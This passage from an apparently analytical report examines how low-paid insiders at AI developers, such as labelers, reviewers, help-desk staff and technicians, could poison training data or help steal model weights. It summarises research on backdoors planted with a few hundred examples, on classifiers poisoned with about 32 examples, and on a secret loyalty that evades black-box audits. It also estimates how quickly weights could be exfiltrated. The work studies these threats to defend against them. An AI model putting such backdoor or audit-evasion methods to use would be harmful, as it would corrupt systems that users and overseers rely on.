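Quality reviewers on low-paid contracts fit the whole profile best, because the developer barely knows them and each can affect the work of many labelers. Help-desk workers also fit it if they can restore access to a sensitive account without anyone else's approval. Gig-work red-teamers fit it when nobody else tests for the same flaw, as do poorly paid experts who write most of the rubrics in a narrow field.

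General labelers have low pay and low visibility but normally lack influence. Data-center technicians have low visibility and middling pay, but seldom have much influence over how a model behaves. Well-paid experts, environment engineers and administrators have low visibility and more influence, though an expert whose project ends next week may be almost as easy to bribe as someone on a low wage. Team leads probably belong in this group, but their pay is less certain. Junior engineers clearly have influence but only partly fit the low-visibility criterion.

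These ratings depend on how the company has set up each job, and small changes can alter them. Requiring a second approval for password resets would remove much of the help-desk worker's influence. The weakest job in the table becomes much stronger when a manager controls 40 rented accounts.

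## How much could one data labeler change in a trained model?

A labeler who supplies 500 of the 100,000 comparisons in a dataset controls 0.5 percent of it. Researchers have planted backdoors by poisoning a far smaller share of a model's training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 250 poisoned documents were enough, regardless of how much clean text the training data contained.

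### What 250 documents did

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text to plant a backdoor. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest models' training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the text, which would have made large models much harder to poison.

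The planted behavior, writing gibberish when a prompt contained a trigger phrase, was trivial. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behavior. Earlier researchers had found it harder to make a model write flawed code or bypass its safeguards than to make it write gibberish.

The result provides little evidence about whether one labeler could control a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). The poison went into pre-training text, which labelers don't write. The researchers also didn't apply realistic post-training to the finished models, which might have removed the backdoor. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 5 on more than 10 trillion tokens, nearly 40 times as much text as the largest model in the experiment.

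A second set of experiments by Souly and colleagues is closer to a labeler's work because it used example conversations, the kind of data supplied by contractors who write model answers. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, further training on these conversations, some of which taught it to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. They found the same pattern in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

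Anthropic argues that the 250-document result is of limited use to attackers because their main difficulty was always getting material into the training set. That is true of outsiders, but labelers add material to it as part of their job.

### How a rater's choice reaches the model

A rater who only chooses between two answers has less control than someone who writes them. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) describes mathematically the two steps by which the choice affects the finished model.

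First, the developer adjusts the reward model so that its scores make the raters' choices as likely as possible. If many raters judge the same two answers and a share p prefers the first, the best-fitting gap between the scores is ln(p / (1 − p)). If 90 percent of honest raters prefer the safer answer, the gap is 2.20 when every rater is honest. If 1 percent of the raters are corrupt and always choose the dangerous answer, p falls to 89.1 percent and the gap to 2.10.

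The developer then trains the main model to earn high scores without straying too far from its starting point. In theory, the trained model gives answer y to prompt x with a probability proportional to

π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/τ)

where π₀ is the probability before this training, r is the reward model's score, and τ sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. If the two answers were equally likely at first and τ is 1, the model gives the safer one 90 percent of the time with honest raters and 89.1 percent with the corrupt ones. A smaller τ exaggerates the raters' preference. At 0.5 the figures are 98.8 and 98.5 percent. Either way, a few corrupt raters barely matter on a question that honest raters also judge.

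A backdoor avoids competition with honest ratings. If an unusual phrase appears in only 200 comparisons and a corrupt rater judged them all, no honest rating contradicts the corrupt ones, however large the rest of the dataset is. The reward model can learn to score dangerous answers highly when the phrase is present and safe answers highly otherwise. But someone has to put the phrase in the prompts, and many raters can't write prompts.

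Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the main model on the comparisons directly, a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). In theory both methods lead to the same model, so flipped choices could corrupt the model under either method.

### Experiments with corrupt raters

Later work builds on an early study by Rando and Tramèr, *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023). They imagined a rater who both writes prompts and judges the answers, as raters did for the public Anthropic dataset they used. Only one person had judged each pair of answers in that dataset. They altered part of it and trained models of 7 and 13 billion parameters on the result, so that a secret word would switch off the models' safeguards.

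Poisoning 212 comparisons, or 0.5 percent of the total, corrupted the reward model. When the secret word was present, the rate at which it scored the safe answer higher fell from 75 percent to 44 percent, which is worse than guessing. But the finished model became reliably corrupt only at about 5 percent, or roughly 2,100 comparisons. In the second step, the model writes new answers and the reward model scores them without the rater, so some of the effect is lost. A labeler with 500 comparisons would have supplied 1.2 percent of that dataset, enough to corrupt the reward model but probably not the finished one, although fewer poisoned comparisons sufficed when they concerned a single subject or when training went over the data more times.

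Later researchers used less poisoned data. *SAFER* (2025) cites one study that planted harmful backdoors through DPO by poisoning 0.5 percent of the data, and another that manipulated models by flipping 0.3 percent of the labels. The labeler with 500 of 100,000 comparisons, or 0.5 percent, would reach both figures. However, the 0.3 percent attack involved calculating which labels to flip, whereas a labeler judges whatever comparisons the platform sends.

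*Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes PoisonBench, a set of tests in which the effect of poisoning grew with the logarithm of the poisoned share of the data. If that pattern holds, raising the share from 0.5 to 1 percent adds as much effect as raising it from 5 to 10 percent, so the first few corrupt raters would have the most effect per person.

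The trigger can be a type of request rather than a secret word. In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) simulated a corrupt rater who altered a small part of the data used for DPO. The resulting model gave harmful answers when a user made a violent request in angry language, including angry phrases that were not in the poisoned data. Users could set off such a backdoor without knowing it existed.

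Theoretical work explains why changing a model's general behavior is harder than planting a backdoor. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) prove that, for a simplified model, an attacker must flip at least ‖g‖ / (2β) labels to produce exactly the model they want. Here ‖g‖ measures how strongly the original data pushes training away from that model, and β limits how much any one comparison counts. If ‖g‖ is 50 and β is 0.1, the minimum is 250 flips. Doubling the honest data roughly doubles ‖g‖, which raises the minimum to about 500.

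Yang and colleagues also cite a proof that attackers who add new comparisons, instead of flipping existing ones, need a number that grows in proportion to the dataset. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) likewise notes that such an attacker may need a large poisoned set. The 250-document result, which seems to contradict this, probably describes a different kind of attack. Honest data counteracts attempts to change a model's general behavior, but a backdoor applies only to prompts that the honest data doesn't cover. A labeler who wanted a model to recommend one brand to everybody would therefore need far more help than one who wanted it to respond to a secret phrase.

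Kusaka and colleagues found that attackers can often get the same effect with fewer flipped labels than earlier methods used, especially when the dataset is large compared with the number of features the reward model uses to score answers. But their attacker can see the entire labeled dataset, whereas a labeler normally sees one task at a time.

### One labeler among 200

Suppose 200 labelers each judge 500 comparisons, and one labeler is corrupt. If each comparison has a single rater, the corrupt labeler decides 500 of the 100,000 comparisons.

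A vendor could instead send each comparison to three randomly chosen raters and keep the majority's choice, so that one corrupt rater could not outvote two honest ones. If a share c of the workforce is corrupt, the chance that exactly two of the three raters are corrupt is 3c²(1 − c), and the chance that all three are is c³. Corrupt raters therefore have a majority on a share 3c² − 2c³ of the comparisons. When c is 1 percent, this is about 0.03 percent, or 30 comparisons in 100,000.

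That calculation assumes that honest raters always agree. When two honest raters disagree, one corrupt vote decides the comparison. If honest raters disagree on 30 percent of comparisons, corrupt raters decide a further 0.3 × 3c(1 − c)² of all comparisons. The table shows how many comparisons out of 100,000 corrupt raters would decide.

| Corrupt share of the workforce | One rater per comparison | Majority of three, honest raters always agree | Majority of three, honest raters disagree 30 percent of the time |
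|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1,000 | 30 | 912 |
| 5 percent | 5,000 | 725 | 4,786 |
| 10 percent | 10,000 | 2,800 | 10,090 |
| 20 percent | 20,000 | 10,400 | 21,920 |

Majority voting protects well on clear-cut questions but very little on close ones. It would usually stop a corrupt rater from approving instructions for making a poison, but not from choosing one of two decent answers because it is favorable to a certain company. The last column somewhat overstates the damage, since an honest third rater would have made the same choice in about half of the close cases.

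The calculation also assumes that comparisons are assigned to raters at random. The man in Kenya who said Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts would have controlled 20 percent of this workforce if all 40 had been on the project. With random assignment, he would have had a majority on 10,400 comparisons even if honest raters never disagreed. If a platform instead assigned work by language and he controlled all the accounts for one language, he would decide every comparison in that language.

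A corrupt reviewer with the final say over 20 labelers' work can decide up to 10,000 comparisons, or 10 percent of the dataset. Majority voting doesn't prevent this if the reviewer can overrule the result. A reviewer who checks only a tenth of that work still decides 1,000 comparisons, twice as many as one labeler.

### Writing the whole task

A person who writes whole tasks can include a trigger, which most raters can't. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Backdoors in RLVR*, using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is training with automatic checks. They added 200 poisoned tasks to sets of 8,000 to 13,000 mathematics, science or programming tasks and trained five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, without changing the automatic check.

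When the trigger was present, models trained only on clean tasks gave harmful answers 11 to 26 percent of the time, compared with 61 to 76 percent for poisoned models. Without the trigger, the poisoned models were about as safe and as good at the tasks as the clean ones, so ordinary tests would have missed the change.

One expert could write 200 tasks, though the linguist who told Dzieza about submitting three or four rubrics a week would have needed about a year. A team lead or a supplier of ready-made environments could deliver that many much sooner.

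An accountant who is the only person writing tasks about an obscure tax rule may not need a trigger. Fifty tasks are only 0.5 percent of a 10,000-task dataset, but they may be the only ones that cover the rule. The model might then give the same wrong advice to everyone who asks about it. This error is easier to find than a backdoor if another accountant tests the model on that rule.

The experiment with the fewest poisoned examples targeted a safety classifier, a separate model that blocks dangerous requests before the main model answers them. In *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter classifier to recognize requests about biological weapons and similar harms. After training on about 32 poisoned examples, the classifier let almost any such request through when the trigger was present, whether the training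 set had 8,000 examples or 33,000. The poisoned examples made up 0.1 percent of the larger set.

Bowers and colleagues repeated the test with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and an internal dataset. With 32 poisoned examples, 67 of 100 harmful requests got past the classifier, and with 128, all 100 did. They ran each version only once. Some poisoned classifiers also became worse at stopping other attacks, which might alert red-teamers, but in others the loss was small. They tested this with fixed sets of attacks and acknowledge that human testers might have noticed more.

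A classifier only has to output yes or no, so it is probably easier to corrupt than a model that writes essays and code. But data labelers may have no part in making one. For example, AI models wrote the training examples for the 8-billion-parameter classifier, so the most likely culprit would be an employee with access to the files. Bowers and colleagues therefore suggest that developers restrict internal access to this data.

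### When honest work helps the poison

Honest labelers' work usually dilutes a corrupt labeler's influence, but *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which it strengthens that influence. The researchers took a model that always answered in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, with no German in them, for a user named Michael. A second copy of the same model, trained on these lists alone, never answered in German. After the researchers mixed in 100,000 ordinary lists that the original model had written for other users, the second copy answered in German to 72 percent of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that mentioned other names.

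The researchers suggest that the ordinary lists provide a contrast. In the poisoned data, the name Michael always appears together with the number task, so training can't separate the two and mostly attributes the German to the task. The clean lists contain the same task without the hidden influence, which leaves the name as the better explanation. A simple formula captures this:

L = 1 / (1 + k/P + k/(a + qC))

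L is the share of the hidden trait that the model picks up, P and C are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and a and k are constants. The value of q ranges from 0 for unrelated clean examples to 1 for clean examples of the same task. With a = 50 and k = 1,500, L is 3 percent for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 similar clean examples raises L to 76 percent, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 3 percent. The researchers chose the constants for illustration, so the close match with the experiment is not independent evidence for the formula.

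The effect also appeared in other tests. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 600 old-fashioned bird names had little influence, but when the researchers added 20,000 modern ones, the model often talked like someone from the 19th century. A more worrying test used examples of cheating on simple tasks. Adding clean examples raised the rate of harmful or hostile answers from 7 percent to 16 percent when the model was given the instructions that had accompanied the cheating.

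In the German experiment, the 8-billion-parameter model began to learn the habit at about 500 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones. The labeler with 500 comparisons supplies almost exactly that share, but couldn't easily copy the experiment, because the poisoned lists came from a version of the same model that the researchers then trained. A second, smaller model also needed a few thousand of these lists. The finding matters more to whoever checks the data, because a vendor that tested a suspicious batch by training a small model on it alone might find nothing wrong, and the backdoor would appear only once the developer combined the batch with everyone else's work.

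### A loyalty that auditors missed

A backdoor that produces gibberish or German is much simpler than a secret loyalty. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built a limited secret loyalty. They trained models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to encourage users with extreme views to commit violence or sabotage that would help a particular politician. The models behaved normally with other users or other politicians. They showed the loyalty in about 70 percent of the conversations meant to activate it.

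Lamerton and Roger then audited the models by talking to them, without looking at their internal workings. Auditors using prepared questions never detected the loyalty without knowing which politician it served, even if they knew what kind of user would activate it. When they knew the politician, the most successful technique exposed the loyalty 17 percent of the time. The models also showed the loyalty less reliably in unfamiliar conversations, so auditors may often have had nothing to find.

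This took far more data than one labeler could supply. The training set held 60,237 conversations, including examples that taught the models when to behave normally. Writing that many would take about 120 labelers at 500 each. The researchers also trained a model to praise the politician whenever it saw a fixed sentence. That backdoor needed far fewer examples, but it began to work somewhere between 640 and 832, which is still more than one labeler's 500.

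Audits can catch cruder tampering. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic without trying to hide it. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three and did not flag either of two harmless models. Someone paying a labeler to tamper with a model would presumably want sabotage that is better hidden.

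### Obstacles for a corrupt labeler

The developer may find the poisoned examples before training. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 conversations from each of several training sets for signs of trouble. When 12.5 percent of the data was poisoned, five of the seven highest-rated conversations were poisoned. When about 3 percent was poisoned, one of the three highest-rated conversations was, and finding that one would still be enough to start an investigation.

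Smaller amounts of poisoned data are easier to miss in a random sample. If a labeler has poisoned 0.5 percent of a dataset, a sample of 100 examples has a 39 percent chance of including at least one poisoned example, and a sample of about 600 raises the chance to 95 percent. If 32 of 33,000 examples are poisoned, a sample of 100 has only a 9 percent chance of including one. An AI monitor can read the whole dataset instead, but a flipped preference is harder for it to recognize than a conversation that encourages terrorism, because a flipped preference looks like an ordinary mistake.

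Later training can weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German gradually faded. But Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a backdoor could survive a full course of clean post-training. They poisoned 0.1 percent of the pre-training text, then turned the models into agents that carry out tasks on a computer. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 93 percent of test prompts. With a different kind of trigger, the figure was only 10.5 percent. The poisoned text came to about 100 million tokens, far more than one labeler could write.

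It is unclear whether these results apply to frontier models, because the evidence on model size is mixed. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the attack worked on 13 percent of prompts for the smallest model and 93 percent for the largest. In Guo and colleagues' mathematics test, the rate of harmful answers from poisoned models in the same family fell from 74 percent at 3 billion parameters to 64 percent at 14 billion. Frontier models have also gone through much more post-training than any of these, with data from many more sources.

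A labeler would also know much less than the researchers did. Rando and Tramèr assumed that the developer would use the same prompts in both steps of training, and most of the other researchers ran the training themselves. A labeler working for an unnamed client may not know whether the work will be used for training. The developer might throw the batch away, use it only for testing, or combine it with data that cancels its effect. The labeler can't experiment to find out what works, and whoever bribed the labeler may not learn for months whether the bribe worked.

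## Could a low-level insider steal model weights?

Someone who copies a finished model gets the weights immediately, whereas a labeler who tampers with training data has to wait for the developer to use it. But few low-level insiders have the access needed to copy a model. Many could more easily cause a smaller loss or make it possible for someone else to steal the weights.

### Four kinds of loss

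Copying the weights does the most lasting damage, because the developer can't take back the copy. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, cites estimates that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Generating a thousand tokens with a finished model cost less than half a cent.

An outsider with an employee's login can use a restricted model only until the developer cancels the login. An unauthorized group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor's access in April 2026, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap* in the newsletter attacksurfaceai. With heavy use, a rival can partly copy a model by training its own on the answers, a practice called distillation. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US agencies have accused six AI firms in China of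 distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale. Anyone with an ordinary account can try to distill a public model, so an insider would matter mainly for a model that the developer hasn't released.

Code and research secrets are harder to guard than weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A stolen method could save a rival a lot of time and money. Thiergart (2025), co-leader of an industry task force, notes in the talk *Security* that such a method may be only a couple of lines of code. The specialists whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that even amateurs could easily get such secrets through people. Someone with no computer access might still pick up a secret by getting into the right room. In October 2026 OpenAI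 disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026).

An insider who steals nothing can still help an outsider get in, for example by resetting a password or letting a visitor into a building.

The table gives a rough judgment of what people in different jobs could contribute to each kind of loss, assuming the developer follows ordinary good practice.

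| Job | Copy weights | Use a restricted model | Take code or secrets | Help an outsider get in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data labeler | Almost never | Sometimes, within assigned tasks | Instructions and scoring guides | Names of projects and staff |
| Red-teamer | Almost never | Yes, sometimes before release | Known weaknesses | By sharing a login |
| Cleaner or guard | No | No | Papers and conversations | Entry to a building |
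| Data-center technician | Only if storage is poorly protected | Unlikely | Little | A physical connection |
| Help-desk worker | Not directly | Through someone else's account | Through someone else's account | A new login |
| Cloud administrator | Possibly, depending on encryption | Possibly | Stored files | Permissions |
| Junior engineer | Some could | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Where the weights are

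During training, thousands of chips each hold part of the model in memory. The software regularly saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, to a storage system so that training can resume after a failure. The developer later copies the finished weights to inference servers, the machines that answer users' questions. These may be in several data centers, some owned by cloud companies. Researchers also need the trained model so they can adjust it or study how it works.

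Most low-level insiders never need a full copy of the weights. Engineers can start training runs and researchers can request measurements through software that doesn't let them copy the weights. Cloud staff can replace a broken machine without being able to read the encrypted data on it.

However, a chip has to decrypt the weights to compute with them. Chipmakers are developing confidential computing, in which the hardware prevents the rest of the machine from reading the data a chip is processing. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft set of requirements for AI developers, notes that current commercial designs are not claimed to withstand physical attack. People who handle the machines therefore still pose some risk, though such an attack would take far more skill than most technicians have.

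Copies of the weights can also exist in unexpected places. Thiergart said in 2025 that some weights were still on researchers' laptops. RAND warns about leftover checkpoints and temporary copies that a researcher forgets to delete. It gives the example of the theft of a laptop on which a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee kept personal data on 17.5 million people. Junior staff who have no permission to open the official copy may be able to reach a stray one.

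The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that a developer can't protect the weights without cutting that number to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

### How long it takes to move two terabytes

The size of a weights file is roughly the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes needed to store each one. A model with 1 trillion parameters at 2 bytes each therefore takes up about 2 terabytes. Storing each parameter less precisely, in 1 byte, halves the size. A training checkpoint can be several times larger because it also contains the numbers needed to resume training.

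A connection of 10 gigabits per second, which is ordinary in a data center, could carry the 2 terabytes out in about 27 minutes. If the hardware allowed only 1 megabyte per second to leave, the transfer would take 23 days at the full rate, or 231 days if the thief used a tenth of it to avoid notice.

Thiergart and colleagues recommend a hardware limit on connection speed because it works even if nobody detects the attempted theft. It also works against insiders, since a valid login doesn't make the connection any faster.

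Output limits work only if the model's weights are much larger than the output it has to send. This is easier to achieve for a model that only the company's own researchers use than for a popular chatbot. If a billion people each received 500 words a day, at about six bytes a word, the answers would total 3 terabytes a day, more than the weights themselves. Spread evenly over 50 sites, that would be 60 gigabytes a day per site. A thief who could use all of one site's allowance could send out the weights in about a month. RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some thought them extremely useful, and others expected them to obstruct legitimate work without stopping theft.

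A network limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying out a storage device, and a pocket-sized one can hold 2 terabytes. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want at least two authorized people present at all times in any area with access to protected models, and a continuous escort for vendors' staff. Neither measure would do much to protect a research secret short enough to memorize.

### RAND's five security levels

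For the 2024 report, RAND's researchers interviewed 32 specialists and compiled 38 ways of stealing weights, most of which attackers had already used against other targets. They sorted them into nine classes:

- running unauthorized code
- misusing existing logins
- undermining the system that controls access
- bypassing that system
- attacks specific to AI
- reaching data or networks that should be out of reach, for example by eavesdropping
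- physical entry
- attacks through suppliers
- human intelligence, such as bribery

Insiders can play a part in most of these classes. For example, an attack through a supplier may begin with one of the supplier's employees.

The researchers then divided attackers into five categories by skill and resources, and proposed a security level to match each. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

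| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some measures that affect insiders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Staff get only the access they need |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stay on servers, and the company tracks copies |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | An insider-threat program, and joint approval for sensitive access |
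| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, and occasional integrity tests of employees |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolated storage, and supervision of everyone who enters |

RAND's level 2 doesn't cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. Level 3 covers both insiders and criminal syndicates, because RAND judged that defending against either takes a similar investment.

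That grouping suits an angry employee who acts alone, but not a technician working for a foreign intelligence service, because the service adds its own expertise and tools to the technician's access. A company at level 3 might stop a technician acting alone but not one with that support.

The higher levels help partly by adding independent layers of security. RAND's benchmark has two layers at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5. A low-level insider can probably get a thief past one layer, so it matters a great deal how many remain.

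Later assessments put the leading developers around the middle of the scale. Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most were between levels 2 and 3. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. But Anthropic's August 2026 risk report had described sophisticated insiders as "out of scope" for its current safeguards.

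RAND considered level 5 impossible to achieve in 2024. The Security Level 5 Task Force, co-led by Thiergart, wrote the draft standard and wants developers to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft assigns every job a sensitivity level based on what the person can access, so a technician with access to the weights would face stricter vetting than a senior manager without it. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet people well enough to keep out a determined state's agents, which is partly why they recommend a two-person rule.

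### An insider who supplies one step

RAND counted an attack as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if further steps remained. This is a sensible test for low-level insiders, who can rarely carry out an entire theft.

Several of RAND's examples from outside AI began with someone outside an organization's core staff, such as a subcontractor or vendor. Hackers based in China used a login they had stolen from a subcontractor to break into the US government's personnel office, and the breach affected tens of millions of background-check records. In 2022 another group broke into Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses, through an outside vendor and gained access to 366 companies. Neither attack required a corrupt insider, but a bribed one could have given the hackers the same access.

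A physical connection can matter just as much. Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's nuclear program, had to reach equipment with no internet connection. According to a press report that RAND cites, the attackers set up several front companies to get one mechanic into the plant with a USB device. Isolated networks also have accidental gaps. One expert told RAND that classified networks had about 300 unintended communications a year. A technician bribed to create such a gap might plausibly call it an accident.

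Help-desk workers who can replace lost security keys can get around two-factor authentication. In Kelly and Shlegeris, *Control & Computer Security*, an interview with a former FBI agent, Shlegeris recalls that Edward Snowden asked colleagues at the National Security Agency for their passwords. Kelly replies that a shared password would no longer be enough, because every secure system now requires a second proof of identity.

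Some insiders could help a thief just by sharing information. A large developer may have many models and storage systems under internal code names, and an intruder who searches for the right one risks setting off an alarm. An insider who reveals the names could shorten the search without touching a protected system, and might not realize they were helping with a theft. RAND points out that recruiters can lie about who they are and invent a purpose that suits the target's beliefs, such as making a secretive company more open.

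Suppose that an outsider must get a valid login, find the weights and get them out, and that success at one step doesn't affect the chance of success at the next. The probabilities below are invented.

| Who helps the outsider | Gets a login | Finds the weights | Gets them out | Whole theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5% | 30% | 10% | 0.15% |
| Someone who knows the internal names | 5% | 90% | 10% | 0.45% |
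| A help-desk worker | 90% | 30% | 10% | 2.7% |
| Both | 90% | 90% | 10% | 8.1% |
| Both, but with a strict limit on outgoing data | 90% | 90% | 0.1% | 0.08% |

Neither insider can steal the weights alone, but together they make the theft 54 times as likely. A company that assessed the risk from each job only in isolation would probably spend too little on checking either insider.

The last row is more encouraging. With a strict limit on outgoing data, an outsider with two corrupt helpers is less likely to succeed than an outsider who has no helpers but faces no limit. If the developer can make one necessary step very hard, it doesn't have to make every junior employee incorruptible. But the calculation applies only if all thieves must take the same route. RAND warns that strong protection against one class of attack doesn't make up for a gap in another. A stray copy on a laptop, for example,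 would let a thief avoid the limit.

### Why most labelers can't reach the weights

A typical labeler works on a vendor's web page and has no account on the developer's systems, so they can't find or copy the model weights.

In principle, a model's answers reveal something about its weights. RAND cites researchers who recovered one component of several OpenAI models by sending ordinary queries. Expert opinions on recovering a whole model ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible. One labeler certainly could not do it. Someone who reads 100 answers of 500 words each sees about 300,000 bytes of text a day. Even if every byte revealed a byte of the weights, which is much too generous, collecting 2 terabytes would take more than 18,000 years.

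Labelers therefore matter much less for theft than for tampering, and a developer worried about its weights should look first at help desks, administrators and junior engineers. The main exceptions are contractors who log in to the developer's own systems, for example to test an unreleased model. Such an account may have more access than it needs, and an intruder might use it to look for weaknesses elsewhere on the network. The developer could remove most of this risk by keeping contractors on a separate system with no weights, source code or staff directory, since they need none of these to rate answers.

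## Have the insiders caught at AI developers been low-level?

Five public cases since 2024 describe an insider at an AI developer or one of its contractors in enough detail to compare them with the corrupt tennis players and umpires. Two of the five insiders were low-level, one an intern and the other an employee of an outside contractor. The other three were engineers, one of whom had reportedly sold millions of dollars of company stock. A court has convicted only one of the five, and nobody has proved that any of them took a bribe.

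### An intern accused of sabotage

In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern two months earlier for maliciously interfering with a research team's training runs. Posts online claimed that he had disrupted more than 8,000 chips and cost the company tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called those figures seriously exaggerated and said its commercial language models had not been harmed. It later sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. He reportedly denied responsibility.

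In this account, nobody outside ByteDance corrupted the intern. Press reports blamed his resentment over how the team shared its computing power, which would make him an aggrieved insider. He also wasn't doing menial work, since a paper on which he was the lead author won a best-paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, soon after the lawsuit became public. He fits the match-fixing profile mainly because he combined low rank with influence, as ByteDance evidently let him run code on machines that other researchers depended on.

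Tampering with training by making experiments fail is conspicuous, because researchers whose work keeps failing will look for a cause. A backdoor would leave the experiments working, so a developer might take much longer to notice it.

### The Google engineer with a second career

The only insider convicted is Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. He worked on software that lets thousands of AI chips operate as a single supercomputer, and his job gave him authorized access to the confidential documents he later copied. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he took more than two thousand pages containing trade secrets about Google's chips and the systems around them, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The charges did not involve model weights.

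The Wire China reports from Ding's trial that he began his job search in August 2020 by writing to a recruiter in China, who by early 2022 had introduced him to six companies with little success. In May 2022 he spoke to the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing startup, and first uploaded Google files to a personal account. Rongshu then offered him the job of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan (about $14,800) a month.

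That August, the chairman sent Ding a screenshot that mentioned Google's internal library and suggested he tell Rongshu's staff about it. Ding replied that it would be better to discuss it in person. He added that the documents were confidential, but that what a person knew was no longer confidential after they left the job. The exchange resembles elicitation, though the chairman may only have wanted a well-informed colleague.

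Ding left Rongshu in 2023 and founded his own company. A Beijing startup program took a 7 percent stake. The program usually pays $300,000 for such a stake, which would value the company at about $4.3 million. Ding seems to have acted more from ambition than from need.

Google's logs contained evidence of the thefts for 19 months before anyone looked. In early December 2023, security staff noticed that Ding had uploaded another 66 files, and an investigator called him. Ding, who was secretly in China, said he had no other job and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. The investigator closed the case. Three weeks later, Google received a tip that Ding had presented his company to investors in Beijing. Investigators searched his older activity only after that tip, and found the earlier uploads, which they might have missed if he hadn't given the presentation.

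The investigators also found that another employee had scanned Ding's badge at the entrance to his building while Ding was in China, according to the indictment as reported in Tucker (2024), *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms*. This colleague may have thought they were covering for a friend who was working from home. The act was small, needed only one person and had an innocent explanation, so it was closer to throwing a single game of tennis than anything Ding did himself.

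Accounts of Ding's rank differ. Google called him a junior employee when prosecutors charged him, according to Newser's *Feds*, while The Wire China calls him mid-level. He had a master's degree and had worked for two leading chip-design companies before joining Google. Google also had some reason to play down his importance, because he had taken its trade secrets.

In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. His lawyers had argued that he was keeping notes for himself, and prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent them to anyone. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August the judge threw out the espionage counts because he saw too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. The judge upheld the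 seven trade-secret counts, though he described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

Each of those counts carried up to ten years in prison. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports that the court sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in total, fined him $2,500 and ordered him to repay almost $190,000. He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. If other courts are as lenient, the penalty in the bribe calculation will often be smaller than the legal maximum suggests.

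### An early engineer at xAI

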